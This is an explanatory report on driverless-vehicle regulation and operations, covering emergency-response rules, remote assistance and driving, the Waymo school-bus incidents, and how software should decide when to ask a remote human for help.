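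The weaker wording is defensible because a robotaxi boxed in by fire engines cannot leave, and a strict deadline might lead it to squeeze past them or drive over a hose. But the weaker wording also lets a manufacturer meet the two-minute duty while its cars are still in the way. A better rule might measure how long cars take to clear an area and excuse those with no safe way out.

Agencies need to arrange access to geofencing messages before an emergency. A manufacturer has 30 business days, about six weeks, to give an agency the information it needs to start sending them, so a fire department that waits until a fire may have to use the telephone instead.

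Inside Global Tech, a technology law blog, suggests that federal law may override California's requirements for the voice device and for a cabin light that shows when the ADS is engaged, because NHTSA regulates vehicle design. The telephone line and the geofencing duty seem less open to that challenge, since they mostly govern how a company runs its fleet.

### When police divert a heavy truck

California's duties are different for heavy freight trucks, which the state has only just begun to admit to driverless testing.

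| Duty | Vehicles under 10,001 lb | Heavy freight trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency line answered within 30 seconds | Yes | Yes, through the First Responder Interaction Plan |
| Voice device on the vehicle | Yes | The statute exempts them |
| Police access to an override, if fitted | Yes | The statute exempts them |
| Geofencing instruction within two minutes | Yes, in both the statute and the DMV's rules | In the statute, but not in the DMV's list of certifications |

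In the last row, the DMV's list covers only lighter vehicles, but the statute's exemption for trucks does not cover geofencing, so on its face the two-minute duty applies to truck developers too.

A harder case is a highway closure where an officer directs all traffic to the nearest exit. A human driver can follow the car in front, but a driverless truck may not be allowed on the road it leads to, because the California DMV requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles cannot operate in autonomous mode outside their declared operational design domain (ODD). Heavy trucks must also keep to suitable routes and stay off most local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less. The DMV kept that restriction because of neighbourhoods and school zones, and a hurried detour may well lead through them.

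Yet the rules require a remote assistant or remote driver to follow the officer's directions when conditions force a detour. If the detour conflicts with limits on height, length or weight, the manufacturer must make sure the truck can park legally while someone checks whether it can get through. Staff may not rely only on consumer maps such as Google's, which omit low bridges and weight limits. The truck may take an alternate route only for safety, "not for the purpose of continuing the movement for a commercial reason".

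Each of these rules is sensible, but together they may leave the truck with nowhere to go. A remote assistant can approve the exit, but the ADS must not drive on that road. A remote driver could take over if the company has one and the data link is good enough. Otherwise the truck waits for someone with a commercial licence. There is seldom a legal parking space at a police roadblock for a vehicle more than 20 metres long.

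The practical remedy is for developers to survey the likely diversions around each stretch of highway in advance and add them to the ODD. The California DMV already requires the ODD to describe how a heavy truck will operate when emergencies, weather or roadworks force it off its route. Surveying diversions is feasible for a single route between two cities but much more laborious for a national network, and some closures will still send traffic down a road nobody surveyed.

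FMCSA plans federal emergency-response procedures for driverless trucks but has not yet adopted them. Until it does, officers in different states may have different powers and instructions for dealing with these trucks.

### The proposal to remove the brake pedal

Taking over or stopping a vehicle is easier when it has a steering wheel and pedals. Some robotaxis, such as those from Amazon's Zoox, have neither. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 135, which covers the brakes of cars and light trucks, requires a foot pedal for the main brakes. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping that requirement for vehicles without manual driving controls. According to NHTSA, vehicles with both an ADS and manual controls would still have to meet every existing requirement. Heavy trucks come under other brake standards, so the proposal does not affect them.

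One reason is that a passenger could press the pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the ADS, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026). The pedal rule also requires manufacturers either to fit a control that no driver will use or to seek an exemption.

The proposal would require systems on board the vehicle to control the brakes. A vehicle that could brake only on outside commands would not qualify, which makes sense because a data link can fail. The summary seems to allow remote staff to request a stop also, provided the vehicle can brake without them.

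Required stopping distances would stay the same, but they would be measured from when the ADS sends its electronic braking command, not from when a foot presses the pedal, as in the present test. Neither test includes the time taken to notice a hazard. That omission matters more in a vehicle without a brake pedal, because nobody in the cabin can brake if the software is late.

The main objection to the proposal is that it removes the last physical means of overriding the software. Passengers would lose less than police officers, because most robotaxi riders sit where they cannot reach a pedal, and the experiments on trained and warned supervisors suggest that an untrained rider would seldom brake in time. A police officer could not drive a car without controls out of the way. Since California requires access to an override only where one exists, the officer would depend on the remote staff,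 or on a tow truck if the data link is down. A simple low-speed control for emergency crews would answer much of the objection without giving passengers a pedal.

The lack of federal performance standards for the ADS itself also supports the objection. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the agency has yet to propose any, and Today's Trucking's *NHTSA proposes removing brake pedal from automated vehicles* reports that NHTSA is developing them separately. If the pedal rule comes first, manufacturers could remove the human control before any federal test shows that the software brakes when it should.

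According to The Brake Report (2026), NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days, to 26 August 2026, after a law firm asked for more time on what it called a highly technical proposal. No final rule is known to have followed. Until one takes effect, a manufacturer needs an exemption from the existing standard to leave out the pedal.

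## How remote staff guide or drive the vehicle

A robotaxi depends on remote staff when its software cannot interpret a scene, and so does a police officer dealing with a stranded robotaxi that has no pedals. If the data link fails while the vehicle is waiting for a remote assistant's advice, the result is usually just a delay, but if a remote driver is steering, the failure can cause a crash.

### One request for help, step by step

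The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published a guideline on remote assistance in 2023. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* explains the guideline with the example of a car that finds construction equipment in its lane. Workers have sprayed temporary lines that lead onto the shoulder, where the car may not normally drive. The ADS recognises the conflict and sends data from its cameras and other sensors to an assistant. The assistant looks at the scene and confirms that the car may follow the new lines. The ADS then drives around the equipment.

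The vehicle starts this exchange. Waymo told Edward Markey, a Democratic senator who questioned seven companies in February 2026, that its assistants "are not passively monitoring" cars to spot trouble, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A car that makes a mistake without detecting it therefore gets no help, so the threshold for requesting help, covered in the next section, is important.

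The remote assistant typically sees camera images and sometimes a display of the objects the software has detected around the car. The images arrive with a slight delay. The assistant also joins in the middle of the event, whereas a driver in the car would have watched the previous minute and might know, for example, that the bus ahead had only just pulled up.

Answers come in several forms, and the easiest ones to give can be the hardest for the vehicle to check.

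| Answer | Example | What the vehicle can check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether a bus has its signals on | Often little, because it asked about something its own sensors left unclear |
| A choice between paths the software proposes | Left or right of a parked lorry | Whether the path is clear and wide enough |
| A path or waypoints that the person draws | Along the shoulder, past roadworks | Whether the path is clear and the vehicle can follow it, but not always whether it is legal |

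Waymo says that its cars can reject an assistant's suggestion and that the onboard system remains "the primary, real-time authority for safe operation". This is a strong protection against a bad path, because the car's own sensors can detect a wall or a cyclist, but a weaker one against incorrect information from the assistant.

The car's software keeps working on the problem while it waits for a remote worker's answer. NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines* quotes a 2024 Waymo post saying that the car uses whatever information it has both before and after the answer arrives. Waymo told Markey that the car usually resolves the question on its own and that advice takes seconds on average, so an answer can arrive after the scene has changed. A careful design would tie each answer to the moment and place of the question and discard it if it came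 too late.

If the car receives no answer from a remote assistant and the software finds no solution, the car should stay where it is or make a minimal risk manoeuvre, neither of which requires a working link. This is fairly harmless for a single car in a quiet street, but an event that triggers requests from many cars at once can leave them standing in traffic while the assistants work through the queue.

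### Driving from a desk

A remote driver usually has a steering wheel and pedals at the desk, and the vehicle does not need an ADS. The vehicle's cameras capture the road, a computer compresses the video, and a mobile network carries it to the desk. The driver reacts, the command travels back over the same network, and every step adds delay.

At 65 miles per hour, a total delay of 300 milliseconds makes the truck travel about 9 metres further before it responds. This adds little to the 44 metres it covers while a driver takes a second and a half to react, and the 141 metres of firm braking after that. The delay matters more for steering, because a truck that points one degree away from the lane drifts about 15 centimetres sideways in 300 milliseconds and has only about half a metre to spare on each side. The error has already grown when the driver corrects it, and the driver may correct too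 far. A varying delay is worse than a constant one because the driver cannot learn to allow for it.

The same delay hardly matters at low speed. At 10 miles per hour, the limit Tesla gave Markey for its own remote driving, a car travels 1.3 metres during the delay. According to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, Tesla lets staff in Austin and Palo Alto take direct control to get a car out of a bad position, but only as a "final escalation maneuver" after every other kind of help has failed. Tesla refused to reveal how often this happens, calling the number a trade secret.

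Waymo says it has never used remote driving for its robotaxis on American roads. Its US-based event response team, which handles crashes and other incidents, can prompt a stopped car to move forward at about 3 km/h to leave a traffic lane. Waymo says the team has done this only in training. This form of assistance is close to remote driving, though at that speed the car travels only 25 centimetres in 300 milliseconds.

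Losing the link altogether is much worse than a slow link, because nobody is then in control unless something on board takes over.

### Where remote driving is safe

Brettin and colleagues start from the failure of the network link. They write that operators now choose where to allow remote operation mainly by measuring network performance. Some researchers have proposed planning routes only along roads with good coverage and slowing the vehicle where the signal weakens. Others would always keep a clear corridor ahead of the vehicle, long enough for it to brake if the link drops. Brettin and colleagues think good coverage is useful but not enough to show that remote operation is safe. The link depends on phone masts and on how many other people are using them, and a vehicle developer controls neither. A second network makes failure less likely but does not rule it out.

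One way to assess remote operation is to follow the vehicle through each mode of operation and ask what would happen if the link failed at that moment. Suppose a vehicle reaches roadworks, calls a remote operator, gets through with the operator's help and then continues on its own. If the roadworks lie within the operational design domain (ODD) of the automated driving system (ADS), the ADS could have driven through them, and it is unclear why it needed a person. If they lie outside the ODD, only the ADS could stop the vehicle after a lost connection, and it was not designed for those conditions. The popular claim that remote operation "extends" an ADS into places it cannot handle therefore assumes a fallback that may not exist.

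One proposal is to give remote operation its own operational design domain (ODD). Remote operation would be allowed only in conditions that the remote operator can handle and in which the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without any link, at acceptable risk. To extend the conditions in which the vehicle can stop itself beyond the domain of the automated driving system (ADS), the proposal adds a dedicated onboard system that only brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. ISO's framework instead treats the manoeuvre as a function of the ADS.

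In the paper's worked example, the ADS can drive in dry weather on a highway with a speed limit of 80 km/h. Remote operation, backed by the stopping system, also works in rain, but neither the ADS nor remote operation works in snow. A regulator could permit the service in summer, with the ADS driving in dry weather and handing over to a remote operator when it rains. If snow starts unexpectedly, the vehicle can still stop itself at that point. The regulator might refuse permission in winter, when snow is likely.

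The safety argument now rests on equipment on the vehicle rather than on the mobile network. Because the vehicle can handle a lost connection, the developer no longer has to prove that the network meets a strict automotive safety rating. However, this places heavy demands on the vehicle. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that a system able to stop the vehicle safely with nobody to take over amounts to Level 4 automation, which remote driving was often supposed to make unnecessary. They would consider leaving the permitted domain only in cases such as a person in imminent danger, a natural disaster or a war zone.

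The paper is conceptual, with no new experiment or simulation, and does not estimate how many crashes the rule would prevent. One of its four authors works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars, but the rule would require such companies to add expensive equipment, so the conclusion is not obviously self-serving.

The argument from the failed link is convincing, but how useful the proposal would be depends on whether stopping in roadworks is much easier than driving through them. Stopping is easier in that the system needs to steer and detect obstacles for only a few seconds. But it must still distinguish a worker from a traffic cone, which may be what the ADS could not do. If stopping is nearly as hard as driving through, S will be barely larger than the ADS's own domain, and remote driving will add little.

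### The Austin school bus

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to break this rule more often. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on.

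Waymo traces the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses picked up and dropped off children, but Waymo refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after a similar incident in Atlanta. In December, the agency told Waymo to describe "the role of remote assistance" in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped bus, and to hand over video of any assistance in these incidents (NHTSA, 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*).

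The best-documented incident happened a few weeks later. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, gives preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane, no central divider and a 35 mph speed limit. The weather was clear, the road was dry and the light was good.

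An empty Waymo Jaguar coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Jaguar sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, in the lane next to the Jaguar, before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Jaguar then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

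The recalled fault made cars drive on on their own. In this case, the car stopped, sent a question to a remote assistant and acted on the wrong answer, so the software remedy Waymo installed in November, as the company describes it, might not have prevented the incident. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No", and its preliminary account does not describe what was on the assistant's screen.

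The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so "No" could mean either that it was another kind of bus or that the lights were off. The traffic may also have misled the assistant, because four drivers had just passed the bus without stopping. Both explanations are guesses until the NTSB reports its findings.

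The board also listed a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. It opened its investigation later that month and expected the inquiry to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so a final report is unlikely before early 2027.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. NHTSA will use the query to examine why. The website Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that NHTSA has closed its original investigation and replaced it with the query.

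Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone detects it. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

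Waymo also claims to be safer around school buses than human drivers. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that its cars commit perhaps ten times as many violations as people do. Checking either claim requires the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars encounter, which NHTSA has demanded. Koopman also asks who, whatever the rate, should decide whether a fleet must stand down while its developer is still trying to fix a known violation, a decision Waymo made alone in Austin.

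### Whether assistants do safety work

The AVSC guideline classes remote assistance as "non-safety critical". Assistants help a vehicle continue its trip but are not expected to notice a danger and step in. When the guideline appeared, Koopman welcomed it and explained that the vehicle "retains full responsibility for safe operation". More recently, he has argued that some assistants perform safety functions.

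The best argument for the guideline is that a vehicle that needs a distant person to prevent a crash becomes dangerous whenever the connection drops, so the protection has to be on board. An assistant who joins late to answer one question is also in no position to watch for a child at the edge of the picture. And if regulators counted every request for help as a safety failure, developers would have a reason to make their vehicles request help less often. Koopman warned in 2023 that the real danger was a vehicle that ought to call for help but "is driving confused without realizing it".

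In Austin, the car contacted remote staff for help. It was stopped, which was safe and legal, and it moved because a person gave it false information. Remote staff are doing safety work, whatever their job description, if their wrong answers can remove a protection and the vehicle does not detect the error.

The law keeps traffic stationary around a stopped school bus because a child may appear too late for anyone to brake. A defender of the guideline could reply that the car's sensors were still monitoring for pedestrians, as Waymo does in its recall report about cars that passed buses, but monitoring does not remove this risk. Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle. Waymo says that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under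 6 before contact. The braking almost certainly made the collision less severe, but a stationary car would not have hit her. She reported minor injuries.

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that after the collision in Santa Monica, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Neither task is driving, but a slow or careless response to an injured child could do harm.

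The AVSC position is therefore better as a design requirement than as a description of what remote assistants do. Assistance is not safety-critical if the people around the vehicle stay safe whatever answer the assistant gives. Judging by the NTSB's preliminary facts, the Austin exchange did not meet that standard. Such a failure can therefore happen, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often.

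A developer could meet the standard by keeping the car still whenever a remote assistant says the school bus's signals are on, and letting it move after a "no" only if its own sensors agree or a second assistant confirms. Cars would sometimes wait needlessly, for instance beside a broken-down bus with its lights stuck on, but waits at school buses are usually short. The alternative is to accept that some answers are safety decisions, and to train, test and keep records on the people who give them accordingly.

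### What companies told Senator Markey

Little public information is available about who the remote staff in the United States are, so Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. He asked 14 questions, including how often remote staff intervene, where they work, what qualifications they have and how long the connection takes (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). His report, published on 31 March, found that the companies differed widely in staff qualifications, response times and the use of overseas staff, according to Carrier Management (2026).

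Waymo says it has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or roughly one for every 36 cars if its fleet then numbered about 2,500. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026) reports that the Filipino staff must hold a car or van licence and have their driving history checked regularly. Waymo also says it screens them for drugs and trains them in American traffic rules.

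Its figure of "a matter of seconds" is how long a car waits for advice, including the time the person spends thinking. It is a poor guide to the delay of the data link, which can be too long for remote driving even when it is only a fraction of a second.

Markey objects that overseas staff may see outdated images, know too little about American roads and give hackers a way in. Buddy Carter, a House Republican, asked the Department of Transportation to investigate. Distance does add delay, and security deserves scrutiny wherever staff work. But the assistant who made the best-known error, the wrong answer in Austin, was in Michigan, so hiring only in the United States would not have prevented it. Some companies have nonetheless made location a selling point. *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that Bot Auto, which develops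 automated trucks, announced in August that its assistants would work in the United States.

The lack of data on how often people intervene is a bigger obstacle. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Wired that companies withhold it because it would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are". That may be true, but a high number could also come from a fleet set cautiously to request help whenever a situation is unclear. Regulators would learn more from how often remote assistants give wrong answers and how often the vehicle detects the error. Senator Markey wants federal oversight of these jobs, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

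### Remote roles in French and German law

France already defines and licenses remote intervention work. The French Ministry for Transportation's non-binding guide *Automated road transport systems* (2024) sets out the rules. "Remote intervention" means switching the system on or off, instructing it to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, approving a manoeuvre it proposes, or changing its route or stops. The ADS performs the driving task throughout, even when the person's instruction takes priority over the software's plan.

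Under French rules, only an authorised person may intervene, and that person must hold a driving licence for the category of vehicle, such as a truck licence for a heavy truck. The rules also separate the operator, who carries out interventions, from the supervisor, who checks that staff follow the procedures. These definitions do not cover remote driving.

The guide is clearer than the AVSC on safety. If a transport system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, its safety demonstration must cover that intervention. Staff who perform remote tasks that fall outside the legal definition but still affect safety need authorisation under the operator's safety management system.

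European Union Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, likewise forbids the remote intervention operator to drive. If a developer's safety concept includes a remote operator, the vehicle must have cameras showing the cabin and the surroundings, and passengers must be able to call the operator. The vehicle must record its requests to the operator and the operator's inputs. Approval authorities must also check that the developer has analysed "errors or misunderstandings of the remote operator", which would include an operator wrongly answering "No" to a question about a school bus.

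Germany has separate rules for assistance and driving. Its road traffic law requires a Level 4 vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk condition when it reaches the limits of its system or its approved area. The law assigns a technical supervisor, who can switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, a remote operator has to assess the situation. Brettin and colleagues find these rules awkward for ordinary requests for help, because a literal reading seems to require a vehicle that has reached a limit to stop first rather than continue with remote advice.

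A German ordinance of July 2025 permits remote driving, including in vehicles with no ADS. The operator must define where the vehicle will drive and under what conditions, including network coverage, weather, time of day and traffic. The vehicle must be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, a fallback that Brettin and colleagues consider essential. The ordinance does not specify in detail how this function should work, so developers and approval authorities must decide whether it is enough for a car to simply brake in its lane.

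## When the system should ask a person

Every decision that the software hands to a remote assistant takes the assistant's time and may keep a vehicle waiting. Developers therefore set a confidence threshold, and the software must hand a decision to a person when its estimated probability of being right falls below that threshold. If the threshold is too low, the software makes mistakes that a person would have caught. If it is too high, the software refers more decisions than the staff can handle, and a fleet can end up stopped in traffic, as Waymo's did in San Francisco in December 2025.

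### Weighing a mistake against a review

Let p be the probability that the software's decision is right, L the loss if a decision is wrong, c the cost of a review, and e the share of cases that the reviewer gets wrong. If the software acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If a person decides, the expected cost is c + eL, because the company pays for every review and still bears the loss when the reviewer is wrong. Asking is cheaper when c + eL is less than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

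p < 1 − e − c/L

Suppose a wrong decision costs $2,000, a review costs $4 and reviewers are wrong 2% of the time. The threshold is then 1 − 0.02 − 4/2,000, or 97.8%. At 97% confidence, acting alone costs $60 on average and asking costs $44, including the reviewer's errors, so the software should ask. At 99%, acting alone costs only $20.

In this example, the reviewer's error rate affects the threshold ten times as much as the cost of a review. Halving the cost raises the threshold only to 97.9%, while halving the error rate raises it to 98.8%. The threshold never rises above 1 − e, however large the loss, because a reviewer who is wrong 2% of the time cannot improve on software that is right 99% of the time.

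A developer has to measure e on the cases that the software hands over, which tend to be the hard ones. Reviewers who are wrong in 2% of all scenes may be wrong in 10% of the ambiguous ones, which would lower the threshold to 89.8%. If the developer kept the old threshold, the software would keep sending people questions that it answers more accurately than they do.

The formula goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters and set out the rule in 1957 and again in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow's machine rejects a character and leaves it for other handling when the probability that its best guess is correct is below 1 − t, where t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. Here a rejection costs c + eL and an error costs L, so t is e + c/L and the two rules are the same.

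### Delay and unequal harms

A waiting vehicle may also hold up other people. If each second of waiting costs d and the answer takes w seconds, the cost of a review rises from c to c + dw. If a car blocking a junction costs $0.50 a second, an eight-second wait adds $4 and lowers the threshold only slightly, to 97.6%. A 20-minute wait adds $600 and lowers it to 67.8%.

No sensible developer would send a car across a junction at 68% confidence. The formula produces that threshold because $2,000 is far too low an estimate of the loss from a possible collision. If the loss is $2 million, the threshold after the same 20-minute wait is still just under 98%. When the queue is long, it is usually better for the car to get out of the lane and park, a third option that the formula leaves out.

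Opposite mistakes also rarely cost the same. At a junction where the traffic lights have failed, a car that enters when it should have waited may cause a crash, while a car that waits needlessly only delays people. Suppose the wrong entry costs $20,000 on average and the needless wait $20, with the same reviewers as before. Comparing the expected costs of going, waiting and asking now gives two thresholds instead of one. The car should go without asking only if it is more than 99.98% sure that entering is safe. It should ask if it is between 96.3% and 99.98% sure. It should wait without asking if it is less than 96.3% sure, because reviewers approve one unsafe entry in fifty, and those mistakes do more harm on average than the wait.

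These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Most wrong decisions on the road cause no harm but some are fatal, so the average loss depends on a few events that a developer may never have seen.

### Why a score of 99% may not mean 99%

The formula needs a real probability, but a neural network produces a score. Its last step converts raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. These look like probabilities, but training keeps rewarding the network for pushing the correct answer's score closer to 100%, even on examples it already gets right. The scores also cover only the answers on the network's list, so they add up to one even when none of those answers fits the scene.

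Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To check it, engineers group past decisions by stated confidence and count how many were right. In this invented example, the software is overconfident at every level:

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 740 | 74% |
| 90% | 2,000 | 1,700 | 85% |
| 95% | 3,000 | 2,730 | 91% |
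| 99% | 4,000 | 3,840 | 96% |

With a threshold of 97.8%, the software acts alone on the 4,000 decisions in the bottom row. The developer expects 40 mistakes (1%), but the software makes 160 (4%). Each decision therefore costs $80 on average instead of the expected $20, so it would have been cheaper to send all of them to a $44 review.

Engineers can correct the scores afterwards with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them into scores. They choose the number using labelled examples that the network did not train on. For a choice between two answers, dividing by about 1.45 turns a stated 99% into 96%, which matches the table. It also turns 95% into 88%, when the true figure is 91%, so one number cannot fix every row. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method cut the average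 gap between confidence and accuracy from about 16.5 percentage points to 1.3 for one network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes.

Recalibration is reliable only while new scenes resemble the ones used to fit it. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested networks on increasingly distorted images and found that calibration generally got worse as the distortion grew, even for networks recalibrated on clean images. A developer who calibrates a system on dry California streets therefore has little reason to trust its confidence scores in a snowstorm, or at night when half the traffic lights are out.

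### Choosing what to hand over

Confidence scores have to be well calibrated, and they also have to rank doubtful cases below easy ones. Software that gives every decision 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which decisions to hand over to a person.

A risk–coverage curve shows how well they do. Coverage is the share of decisions that the software makes alone, and risk is its error rate on that share. In the table above, the error rate is 4% when the software makes only the 40% of decisions it is most confident about. The rate rises to 6.1% at 70% coverage, 8.1% at 90%, and 9.9% when the software decides everything. The developer can see how much the error rate falls as more decisions go to a person. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used this trade-off in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* to choose a threshold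 with a statistical guarantee. On a large collection of everyday photographs, their system kept its error rate to 2% while answering for almost 60% of the images, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the system's top five.

Nobody outside the companies can draw this curve for a robotaxi fleet, because it requires the number of decisions the system hands to a person. Axios reported that none of the companies gave Senator Markey that number.

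Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), gives a set of answers rather than one answer with a score. The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 98%. The developer takes, say, 999 labelled examples that the network has not seen and records how far the correct answer's score fell short of 100% in each. The developer then sorts these shortfalls from smallest to largest and takes the 980th. If that shortfall is 93 percentage points, the set for any new scene includes every answer that scores at least 7%.

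Suppose a car's software gives 90% to "the traffic light is dark", 8% to "the light is red but glare hides it" and 2% to everything else. Two answers pass the 7% mark, so the car should ask. If the first answer scores 97%, no other can reach 7%, so the car can act alone. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applies this method to robots doing household and warehouse-style tasks, not driving.

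The method is attractive because its guarantee holds even if the raw scores are badly calibrated. But the guarantee is an average over all scenes, so the error rate can be higher in those where the software acts alone. Out of 10,000 decisions, about 200 sets may miss the right answer. If the software acts alone on 5,000 of those decisions and all 200 misses fall there, its error rate is 4%, well above the 2.2% limit from the cost formula. The method also requires new scenes to come from the same mix as the labelled examples, so the guarantee no longer holds in a citywide emergency, when it would be most useful.

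### Errors made with confidence

A confidence threshold catches only the mistakes that the software makes with low confidence. If the software classifies a closed lane as open with 99.9% confidence, the car drives in and no assistant sees the scene. Raising the threshold hardly helps, because people then have to review thousands of correct decisions for each confident mistake it catches.

California's DMV blocked Waymo's cars from state freeways after some had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). These incidents may have been confident errors. The cars' logs would settle this by showing whether the software registered any uncertainty before driving on.

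The system needs checks other than the confidence score to protect against confident errors. The car can ask a person when the sensor comparisons used to detect faults show a disagreement, or when the road ahead doesn't match the map. It can also measure how much a scene differs from its training data. Several networks can vote, although networks trained on the same data often make the same errors. For a few situations where an error could have severe consequences, such as a stopped school bus, a fixed rule can keep the car still regardless of its confidence.

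Random audits find confident errors, but too late to prevent them. If people check 200 of the 4,000 decisions that the software in the table made at 99% confidence, they should find about eight mistakes, compared with two if the scores were well calibrated. That difference is enough to show that something is wrong with the scores.

### How a threshold sets the workload

Each threshold for asking a person also affects how many agents the fleet needs. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles, if each vehicle sends one question an hour and each question takes an agent 30 seconds, the total is 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to occupy 8.3 agents on average.

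Nine agents could handle the average rate of requests, but requests arrive in clumps. Under the standard queueing assumption that requests and answering times vary at random, about three requests in four would have to wait, for 45 seconds on average. With 13 agents, only one in ten would wait, for about six seconds on average, though each agent would be idle more than a third of the time.

If something makes every moving vehicle send ten requests an hour, the 13 agents can answer 1,560 of them, which is enough to keep about 156 vehicles moving. The other 844 stand still. A typical vehicle drives for six minutes, stops to send a request and waits 32 minutes for the answer. Just over half the fleet is stationary after the first six minutes.

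Keeping all 1,000 vehicles moving would take at least 84 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of questions is cheaper. If 500 vehicles send questions about traffic lights during the same blackout, one person could in principle answer most of the question for all of them.

A threshold that suits one vehicle can be wrong for a fleet because the formula treats the burden of a review as fixed. When agents are busy, each new question also delays every vehicle behind it in the queue. A well-run system would have agents first help the vehicles whose waiting does the most harm, such as one blocking a fire station, and have the rest park.

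### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo gave its first explanation of how its cars responded in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests produced a "concentrated spike" and a backlog, and slow answers added to the congestion.

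Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 January in answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Three weeks earlier, the company had refused to say how many vehicles had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo told the CPUC that 829 of its cars had spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It said that requests surged at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. A car that had requested confirmation stayed where it was until an agent answered.

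The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the state's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops. The Voice of San Francisco points out that only about 800 cars entered the area, so some stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and others mistakenly reported the number of stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

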